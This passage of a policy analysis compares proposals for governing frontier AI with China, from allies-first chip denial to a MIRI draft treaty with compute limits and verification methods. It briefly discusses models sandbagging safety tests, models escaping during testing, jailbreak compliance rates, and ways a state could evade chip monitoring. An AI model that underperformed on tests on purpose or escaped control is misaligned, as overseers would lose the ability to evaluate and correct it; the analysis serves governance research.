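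Iverson expects some people to dismiss his plan as "neocolonial bullying", since rich countries would write the rules and impose them on poorer ones. He replies that somebody has to apply pressure, and that second-tier countries gain the most because they benefit from large cuts in emissions at a lower cost. A government could agree that it would gain and still object to having no say in the rules.

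A lower standard for some members is riskier in AI, where a single careless developer might cause a catastrophe. A second tier might suit states without frontier developers, but China would have to meet the full standard for its most capable models.

### When people played the governments

People playing governments were harder to persuade than the simulated states. In July 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had 25 experts act out 2027 to 2032 in a one-day game. CSIS's *Power and Planet* describes three teams, representing emerging markets, China, and the G7 with Australia and South Korea. The organisers told the G7 team to found a climate club.

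The American side would not tolerate China in the club. The G7 team then spent so long settling its own disputes, especially those between the American and European players, that it had little time to recruit anyone. Turkey joined and stayed after the EU offered faster accession talks and South Korea promised investment. Mexico joined but left when prices rose and it saw fewer economic opportunities inside the club. India, Brazil and Indonesia never joined.

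China did no better with a rival group, the Inclusive Green Belt. It offered technology and investment but wanted tariff-free treatment for Chinese green goods, and no country signed up. In the last round, China banned exports of technology for processing critical minerals. By the end, trade tensions were worse and climate ambitions only modestly higher.

One game can't show what governments would do. The players had no model of what their choices would cost, and they could ignore political limits that real leaders face. But some of their behaviour resembles what a real government later did. In the game, Mexico and Turkey asked to keep Chinese investment after joining the G7's club, much as Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO two years later.

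### Wide membership or strict rules

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a group should begin with the states most committed to its purpose and admit others later. Reluctant states would probably weaken the first rules if they helped write them. If they join later, they have to accept the stricter rules already in place, and the founders can wait until they are willing to. By this argument, an AI club should settle its rules before it admits China.

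The usual reply is that late entrants resent rules they didn't help write. They may stay out, or join and do as little as they can.

The ozone treaty gives each side some support. Its founders wrote the first controls before China joined, but China came in only after helping to change the terms. At the London meeting that created the fund, members also tightened the controls, replacing a planned 50 percent cut in CFCs by 2000 with a complete phase-out in industrialised countries. They could make the treaty both wider and stricter because poorer countries got money and later deadlines, while rich countries faced tougher deadlines.

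Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, borrow much of this design. Their club would have a fund for developing countries and give some of them, but not the largest emitters, until 2055 instead of 2050 to reach net-zero emissions. Members that missed their interim targets would pay a rising tariff, a penalty for cheating that the ozone treaty's trade ban lacks.

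An AI club couldn't offer China ten extra years to comply, since frontier models change within months. It could instead let China help draft the rules before qualifying for the benefits. That would risk some of the weakening that Downs and his colleagues feared, but the founders could limit it by deciding beforehand which dangerous capabilities the rules had to cover.

### CFCs had substitutes

Complying with the Montreal Protocol cost little because other chemicals could replace CFCs in most uses. China's Ministry of Light Industry used this to argue that the country could give up CFCs without serious economic harm. Western chemical companies were investing in substitutes, so they could hope to profit from the change.

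China joined fairly quickly when it could replace the controlled chemicals, but it was much slower to accept controls on methyl bromide, a widely used pesticide for which its farmers had no good substitute. The treaty's members added methyl bromide in 1992. Alternatives existed abroad, but China had not tested them in its own soils and climate, and its agriculture ministry and tobacco monopoly opposed the controls. China did not accept the amendment until April 2003, even though accepting it earlier would have brought money for trials. Weaker pressure may also explain part of the delay, because the trade penalties for methyl bromide came later than those for CFCs.

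AI capability is more like methyl bromide. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a weaker model is a poor replacement for a stronger one, particularly for an army that expects its rival to have the stronger one. A club that limited capability would ask China to give up what it wanted.

Other safety rules would cost much less, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities or reports an accident can usually still sell the model. The closest thing to a substitute would be a model that kept its useful skills but couldn't help anyone make a pathogen. A club's fund could pay for research on such models. This approach would work less well for hacking, because the skills that help a programmer repair software also help an attacker break into it.

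A fund could also pay for tests and inspections in China, but probably no grant would be large enough to make Beijing accept a permanent disadvantage in military AI.

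## Proposals to secure an allied lead first and bargain with China later

Allies-first proposals would keep chips and models from China, putting it at a disadvantage in AI whether or not Beijing agreed. The best-known version comes from Anthropic, an American developer that competes with Chinese firms, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### What each proposal would deny China

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use this lead to set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps in its controls open. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and army.

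To secure an allied lead, Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools, as well as measures against distillation and support for exports of American AI. It favours safety talks with Chinese experts but doesn't say what China could do to have the controls lifted.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed a slowdown. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said these steps need not happen strictly in order, so he did not insist on leaving China until last. But he didn't want a slowdown to let China overtake, and he backed limits on its access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express'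 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the policy as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

O'Keefe's earlier "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposed a club whose members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use measures such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. Because these measures would target non-members, the plan's effect on China would depend largely on whether China could join.

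In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency found that it met the agreed safeguards. A state that failed could comply later and ask for a new decision. China could therefore qualify by meeting the safeguards, which makes this part of his plan a form of conditional admission.

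Belfield also proposed a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together. The project would start with a pilot, grow with each generation of chips and eventually absorb most private frontier development. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase and cover monitoring and perhaps inspections. China would not join the project because Belfield considered the risk of espionage too high.

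The two parts of Belfield's plan partly conflict. He suggests chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the allied project for a time. Even if China met every safeguard, it could then buy only the previous generation.

### The case for leaving China out at the start

The argument for a lead depends on four claims:

- Denying China chips and models can create a lead that lasts.
- The leader will spend the lead on making AI safer.
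- China won't respond with haste, theft or force.
- A larger lead will win a better agreement later.

If all four are true, excluding China at first could lower catastrophic risk more than admitting it would. Anthropic expects a close race to leave companies less time for testing and governments less willing to require it. It also points to weak safeguards in China. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models they tested.

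The best example of a lead improving safety comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the Firefox browser's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws.

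Anthropic has an interest in this policy, because barriers to distillation would protect it from cheaper copies of its models and chip controls would weaken its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already winning the commercial race. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. That is slightly unfair, because the May paper does consider whether controls might spur China to make its own chips or use chips more efficiently. But Anthropic answers both objections briefly and in its own favour, so its claims are worth checking against other people's estimates.

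### How long a lead denial could create

The Institute for Progress estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting chips that the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, it expected this to give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which reports the estimate, notes that this leaves roughly the seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured.

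These figures give a rough test of Anthropic's hopes. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the American lead, assuming every doubling counts equally. Ending distillation completely would bring the lead to about 13 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. Reaching 24 months with compute alone would require an advantage of about 170 to one.

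Anthropic would reply that the past is a poor guide because AI now helps build better AI. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, so its lead could grow by itself. Anthropic also cites a forecast that Huawei's total chip output, measured by computing power, would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. If China had no other source of chips, such a halving would add about three months to the American lead.

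Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued in *Against racing to AGI* that if each advance at the frontier costs more than the last, a follower can catch up more easily than the leader can pull away. They acknowledged that this might not hold if AI does the AI research.

Ending distillation completely would be difficult. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that hiding its models' full reasoning cut the useful data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but the company expects them to find ways around it. A customer who uses a model to write software must still see the code and many of the model's actions, and a Chinese developer can train on those. A lead of about a year therefore seems possible if enforcement improves a good deal, but there is much less support for a lead of two years.

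### Spending the lead

Amodei thought that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it "bought us even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. He saw little use for extra time in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but researchers can learn a lot from current models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that if development goes twice as fast, a newer model replaces each one in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it.

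But a leader that slows down alone can't delay a dangerous capability by more than the length of its lead. Suppose American developers would reach the capability in January 2028 and Chinese developers seven months later, in August. If only the Americans slow down, whether by stopping for 12 months or working at half speed for 24, they reach it in January 2029, five months after the Chinese. The first dangerous model would arrive only seven months later than it otherwise would have, because Chinese developers would still build one in August 2028.

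The table assumes that China continues at its usual speed, except in the last column.

| American lead at the start | After a one-year delay | After a two-year delay | How much China must slow down to keep the US level after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months behind | 20 months behind | 8 months |
| 7 months | 5 months behind | 17 months behind | 5 months |
| 12 months | Level | 12 months behind | None |
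| 24 months | 12 months ahead | Level | None |

If the United States had a lead of four to seven months, the slowdown Amodei wants would put China ahead unless China slowed down too. Even Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months would be only just long enough. If the United States also wanted to be six months ahead when it started bargaining, it would need a lead of 18 to 30 months.

Amodei replies that he wants a coordinated slowdown, which he thinks could preserve the American lead. His own company's measures are also much smaller. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of a seven-month lead. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile Freedom Bunker article about his November essay, reports that Anthropic also bars a new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later ones for 14 days, and that Amodei wants Congress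 to require 60 to 90 days. Under that requirement, a company that trained two such models a year would lose four to six months a year if each wait delayed its next model by the full period. The actual loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models. The present lead could absorb a year of these delays, but probably not much more.

### Would China slow down too?

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, even without an agreement. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from American models, buy training data after the price has fallen and copy proven methods. If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing a model, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably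 preserve the American lead, while limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

This is a good reason to doubt that China would carry on at the same speed. But although an American slowdown would deprive Chinese developers of further help, they would keep what they have already learned.

Curbing distillation of American models would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make China less dependent on those models, so an American slowdown would slow China less. The United States shouldn't count on getting the full benefit of both a longer lead and China's dependence.

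Limits on compute have a similar drawback. By the institute's figures, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead, but they would also slow down by only about three months. To slow down by a year, they would have to give up more than nine-tenths of their compute.

Release delays don't slow development. They give defenders time to repair software before criminals get a new model, but they offer little protection against a model that escapes during testing.

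### What the lag figures leave out

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is based on released models, and American companies often wait months to release their best ones. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for this delay.

ChinaTalk also thinks the gap is smallest in coding, where Chinese developers seem to have learned most from American models. In one campaign, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Claude, mainly about software engineering and long tasks. A model that codes well can help with hacking and with building its successor, so the lead in coding could be dangerously small even if the average lead is comfortable.

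Months are also an awkward measure of a lead, because if AI research speeds up, a seven-month gap in 2028 could contain far more progress than it would now. A stolen model could also close the gap immediately. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would become military dominance when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. Anthropic's second future depends partly on factors other than model quality, since in it China benefits by using slightly weaker models more effectively.

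### Whether the leader would be careful

A longer lead over China wouldn't remove the pressure on each American developer to keep pace with the others. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone will therefore lose ground to American rivals before it loses any to China. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was delaying its next model.

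None of the policies in Anthropic's May paper would require American developers to use the lead for safety. To address this, Amodei later proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, along with embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. But President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If Washington tightens the chip controls and Congress doesn't pass the safety laws, the allies will have a lead but no obligation to use it for safety.

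Belfield would remove much of the competition by bringing the developers into one project. That would make it easier for them to slow down together, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which he admits is notorious for delays and overruns.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of the choice between speed and safety. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

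If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will not try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise *s* to that level, up to the maximum of 1.

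If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts that chance to 40 percent, which supports Anthropic's case. But halving the enmity instead has the same effect.

Only the follower's enmity matters here, because the leader has to worry about how much risk the follower would take to avoid losing. If denying China chips doubled the American lead but also doubled China's fear of losing, it would not improve safety. In the model, danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which is a problem for any club that publishes test results. The model leaves out theft, sabotage and bargaining, so it can't settle whether denial is wise, but it shows why the follower's fear of losing matters as well as the length of the lead.

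### Haste, theft and force

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game in which two countries each choose whether to race. In the usual view, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is always the better choice. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe, including nuclear war. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. They caution that only the order of these numbers should be taken seriously.

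Even with the reduced payoffs, a country never does worse by racing if its choice has no effect on its rival. It gets 3 either way if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on their further argument that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. Suppose American racing would make China certain to race. The United States would then get 1 by racing, and would do better on average by holding back if there were more than a one in three chance that China would hold back too.

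They cited 2025 research that found little public evidence that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence, and they feared that treating China as if it were racing would cause it to start. Anthropic considers Beijing highly motivated to lead. Both views could be right, since a government can want to lead without making speed its first priority.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as refusing to slow yourself and trying to slow your rivals. Amodei can fairly object that he isn't proposing a race, because he wants American developers to slow down, but his plan also aims to slow their rivals. Chinese state media noticed the second aim. According to Alberto, Global Times called his September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers.

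China's easiest response to exclusion would be to steal American models. A widely used security scale has five levels, and only the highest is supposed to withstand the best-resourced state spies. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three and doubted that they could reach the top levels within a few months. A longer American lead would make a stolen model more valuable to China. Anthropic says it is currently delaying training partly to improve security, but a company can hardly be sure it has shut out every spy.

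Force is less likely but would be far worse. A state that expects to lose the race badly can accept its rival's dominance, seek an agreement or make threats. Belfield lists cyberattacks, blockades and even military strikes among the possible threats. The state's fear could be rational, because AI might help one country find another's nuclear submarines, which would make the second country doubt that it could retaliate after an attack.

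Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It might do so once it exists, but the dangerous period would come earlier, when Beijing could see the advantage coming and still had time to act. To reduce this danger, Belfield proposes including allies, since it would be hard to persuade several governments in secret to join a surprise attack. The project could also show China edited versions of its risk assessments. These measures might calm Beijing somewhat, although it would still see its main rivals combining against it.

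### The bargain that comes later

Anthropic argues that talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives Washington leverage over AI governance and trade. The 1990s offer some support for this, since China rewrote its nuclear export laws partly to get American technology that it couldn't easily replace. But Washington was willing to supply that technology, whereas Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while seeking cooperation. China would then be negotiating over safety with no prospect of getting the chips, which are what it wants most.

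The United States could instead offer to slow its own developers. That might interest Beijing, which is behind and would have a chance to catch up. But Washington would have to make the offer before using up its lead by slowing down alone, because afterwards it would have little left to trade. A larger lead could also make Washington less interested in a deal, and Beijing is unlikely to sign one that would keep it a year or two behind. Such a bargain is easier to imagine as a joint halt with limits on both sides.

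This sequence could also take too long. Belfield expects decisions about expanding the allied project every one to two years. If the pilot, the expansion and the absorption of other developers each took that long, agreements with China would come three to six years after the start. He presents this as gradual institution-building, which took decades in the nuclear case. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so by its own forecast the bargaining could begin after the most dangerous systems exist.

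The allies could write the first rules without China but publish from the start what China would have to do to get chips, roughly as Belfield's chip agreement does. This would preserve most of the advantage of moving first and give Chinese officials who favour stricter testing published terms to show their colleagues. If the allies keep the terms to themselves until their lead is secure, China will spend those years building its own chips and will have no reason to adopt safety rules, since doing so might never get it admitted.

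## A draft treaty with the United States and China as founding members

The allied plans would admit China last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at MIRI published in November 2025, makes China a founder alongside the United States. The two countries would stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would try to stop everyone else from developing it. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build such systems safely, which the drafters think could take decades.

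### What the two countries would sign

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update the detailed rules, but either country could veto its decisions. Other states could join the treaty but would have no vote, even on amendments, unless the council added them as members. This would give Washington and Beijing the extra influence that powerful states tend to want, but the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies the treaty depends on, would have good reason to object.

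The main limits count the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing |
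| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model in 2024, three times what the treaty would allow. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the treaty limits computing power instead, with a wide margin.

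The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could train a modest model quickly but a banned one only very slowly. Countries would have 120 days to declare every larger cluster, although the drafters' timetable allows until the second year to find the smallest ones.

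Companies could keep running their existing models, and the technical body could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The treaty's most unusual provision would ban or closely supervise research into better general-purpose training methods, faster AI chips and ways to train across scattered sites. The drafters say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because better methods would let developers build stronger models without exceeding the limit on operations.

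### The treaty's own outsiders

This design includes China but still shuts other countries out. Members would deny non-members chips and chipmaking equipment, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests they could also ban imports of non-members' AI services. If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

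Countries that joined could use the members' shared computing clusters for approved purposes. Poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs paid, and the founders would do much of the expensive early monitoring.

Unlike a denial club, the treaty would let a country escape these penalties by accepting the same limits as everyone else. If China joined, American chip controls would lose much of their effect on it, since chip sales between members would normally go ahead. But the whole council would have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, so Washington could still stop ASML from selling China its best machines.

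Leaving would be much harder than joining. A country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would also remain exposed to sabotage or attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. A small state might have to accept these terms, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China scrap its chip factories.

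### How each side could check the other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to check compliance when a powerful state is prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher later helped draft the treaty. The paper's estimates of readiness date from November 2024, so the last column below is a cautious reading of them.

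| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and counts | Chips that someone bought but nobody declared | Who owns chips and where they are | Yes for new chips; patchy for old or smuggled ones |
| Inspections and cameras | Missing, added or altered chips at a declared site | The site's layout and security | Yes, if the host lets inspectors in |
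| Slow links between groups of chips | Attempts to rewire chips for large-scale training | Very little, since nobody reads the code | Probably, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running samples of past work | False reports of what chips were doing | Code and model weights, if security fails | Not in 2024, when it needed one to five more years |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large undeclared data centres | Possibly the watching state's own methods | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones |
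| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Researchers and what they know | Yes, but nobody can count on a tip |

New chips would be the easiest to track, because the most advanced ones come from fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it to a data centre. Chips could also answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show roughly how far the chip is from the server. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in the chip's place. In late 2025 the treaty's drafters knew of no significant progress on making such chips secure, and they still expected the work to take two to five years.

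After finding the chips, inspectors would still need to check how they are used. One of the more promising checks relies on the difference between training a model and running it. During large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, which requires very fast connections. A chip answering users' questions mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups, and use cameras to check that nobody adds cables. The slow links might also block legitimate work with images and video, and the check would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

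Inspectors would learn more by re-running past work. A data centre would keep a detailed log of its work, and inspectors would repeat small samples to see whether the results matched. They would then add up the chip time they had confirmed and check that the unconfirmed time was too little for a banned training run. To protect secrets, they would repeat the work in a data centre both countries trusted. Building one could take years, because each government would need to be confident that nobody had hidden a back door in the chips.

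Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre and read its code doesn't need a tamper-proof chip. So the methods that are ready soonest are often the ones a government would find hardest to accept.

### Following one hidden data centre

Suppose China signs the treaty but leaves 5,000 H100s off its declaration and installs them in an old factory. The United States could do much the same on a naval base.

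American officials would first compare sales records with China's declaration. Five thousand missing chips might not stand out, because the drafters think smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Chips made in China would be even harder to count if Beijing falsified the records before monitoring began.

Satellites probably wouldn't find the site either. It would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously suggested that detection might work above 50,000 chips.

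The factory is more likely to be discovered through the people involved. It would need technicians, electricians and AI researchers, and the treaty would let inspectors interview researchers and track where they worked. A cooling engineer, for example, could report the site and ask for asylum, which the treaty promises to whistleblowers and their families.

Washington could then ask Beijing for an explanation, due within five days, or ask the council directly for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, China would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials could watch the factory and search vehicles leaving it. Once inside, inspectors would easily recognise a data centre from its racks and cooling equipment.

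The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so China, one of its two members, could block any inspection by voting no. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule has the same flaw. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both countries voted against it.

Washington would still learn something from a refusal. It could respond with sanctions or sabotage, and the treaty says members shouldn't treat a proportionate attack on a banned project as aggression. It is very hard to believe that two nuclear powers would follow that rule. The drafters' main examples of force are strikes on Iraq and Iran, neither of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Between the founders, the realistic penalty is that the other country would leave the treaty and resume the AI race.

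Even a prompt inspection might come too late to prevent a breach. At the chip speed the drafters assume, 5,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. This may not matter much, because the limit is meant to be well below the dangerous level. A run a thousand times larger would take the same chips more than six years.

China could cut the training time to about four months by linking 20 such sites, or to five if the distance between them made training 30 percent less efficient. But it would also have to keep 20 sets of staff quiet. If each site independently had a 10 percent chance of a leak during the run, the chance of at least one leak would be 88 percent.

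### Why both countries would have to be inside

The argument for founding a treaty with both countries has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm both countries, wherever it began.
2. No safety regime can work while a major developer stays outside.
3. Members can detect breaches in time to stop them.
4. Both governments would prefer restraint by both to a race.

If all four are true, each government has good reason to accept limits as long as the other does.

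### Do the leaders believe in the danger?

The argument that a catastrophe would harm both countries is strongest for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, since neither would stop at a border. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which can target one country. A Chinese official might also think the worst outcome is a superintelligence that works as intended and is controlled by the United States.

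Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to accept the drafters' view of the danger. In mid-2025 the drafters judged that neither was worried enough to halt AI development. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI incidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.

The drafters reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least that chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is alarming, but most of the researchers put the chance lower. The drafters add that governments might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI by terrorists. Those reasons would justify some limits, though probably not a ban on training a model the size of DeepSeek's from 2024.

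### Could a treaty work without China?

The drafters expect that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. On this view, both countries have to join the treaty and also restrain others.

China's membership also matters because China makes chips, and if it stayed outside the treaty it could supply countries that members refused to supply. The MIRI team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make the most advanced AI chips.

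People who favour denial have a serious objection. Scher and Thiergart accept that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if it had strong export controls and kept its model weights very secure. It could then regulate frontier AI through its own laws. But so far the controls haven't kept Chinese models far behind, and American companies can't be sure of keeping out the best state spies. If both of these changed, denial could become a better substitute for an agreement.

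Smaller countries outside the treaty would still cause trouble, because researchers could move to them and companies could send banned work there. The MIRI team argues that a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage, so the treaty could work without every country joining. This is plausible as long as frontier AI needs a lot of chips.

### Cheating, better algorithms and spies

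Training clusters may not stay easy to find. The drafters cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 400 five years later. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be easy to find, but one of 400 would be close to the size at which the drafters expect detection to become quite difficult.

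The research ban is meant to prevent this. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, so governments could keep track of many of them. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but a few people testing ideas on ordinary computers might not. A single good idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, a design introduced in 2017, is thought to have been worth about two years of normal progress.

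The permission to keep running existing models is another weakness. In August 2025 the drafters thought models weren't yet capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much on their own. That judgement now looks dated, since Anthropic has begun waiting two weeks before letting some new models help build their successors. If a permitted model can do banned research, inspectors would have to monitor what people use it for, which is much more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

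Inspection would also give each country a chance to spy on the other. Before a monitored training run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The inspectors couldn't take storage devices away, but they could remember what they saw. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments, so both could learn a Dutch or Korean company's secrets.

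Some stolen secrets would matter less under the treaty, because neither country could lawfully use a stolen training method in a large new model. Either country could still keep the method in case the treaty collapsed. Using slow links between chips would reveal much less than reading code, so it seems a better place to start.

Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites and more automated monitoring, which would make the treaty easier for generals to accept. But a government that wanted to cheat would then know to put its chips at those sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres away from military bases, but this helps only if both armies are willing.

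### Whether both prefer restraint

A government's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to win the race and how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. As an invented example, suppose it values winning safely at 1, restraint by both countries at 0.7, losing safely at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0.

If the United States thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, a race without any risk of catastrophe is worth 0.84 to it. A 10 percent risk reduces that to about 0.76, which is still better than restraint. Washington would prefer the treaty only if the risk were above about 17 percent. China, with a 20 percent chance of winning, would value the race with a 10 percent risk at only 0.32 and would choose restraint.

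The result changes if a catastrophe is much worse than getting nothing. If it is worth −5, a 10 percent risk makes the race worth about 0.26 to the United States, and restraint is clearly better. The drafters' claim that a 10 percent risk should be enough therefore depends on leaders seeing extinction as far worse than losing to a rival. Most people would, but a leader who doubts the danger, or thinks defeat would be nearly as bad, might not.

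China's choice is less certain than these numbers suggest. Existing models could keep running, so American companies would start the halt with better models than Chinese companies. Beijing might value that sort of restraint at much less than 0.7. The drafters see the opposite problem for Washington, which would be giving up its lead.

A government that wants both countries to stop might still hope to continue in secret while the other complies. Verification has to make that hope unrealistic, and at present it could do so better for very large projects than for small ones.

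### Agreements that don't limit capability

The two governments could agree to much less. The drafters describe a series of stages, and the early ones would not limit what anyone builds. The countries might promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids. Later they could give notice before very large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems. The reports would cover the hardware and data centres behind those systems but not the weights or algorithms.

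The two countries could also check each other's safety tests. A protected part of a chip would run only code that both had approved and compute a short digital fingerprint of the model being tested. If it matched the fingerprint of the model in use, inspectors would know that the developer hadn't substituted a safer model for the test. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this needed one to four more years of work.

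The tests themselves are a bigger problem. A developer could train a model to do badly on them, and an advanced model might do so on its own. Testers can also miss an ability because they don't know how to bring it out.

A stricter version would require each developer to write a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe, for an international committee to review. Countries could also agree on how their models should behave, for example that the models should refuse to help anyone break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart estimate that making that work would take "1–100? years".

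Both governments would accept these agreements more easily because their companies could keep building better models. But the race would also continue, since advance notice of a training run gives the other country no right to stop it.

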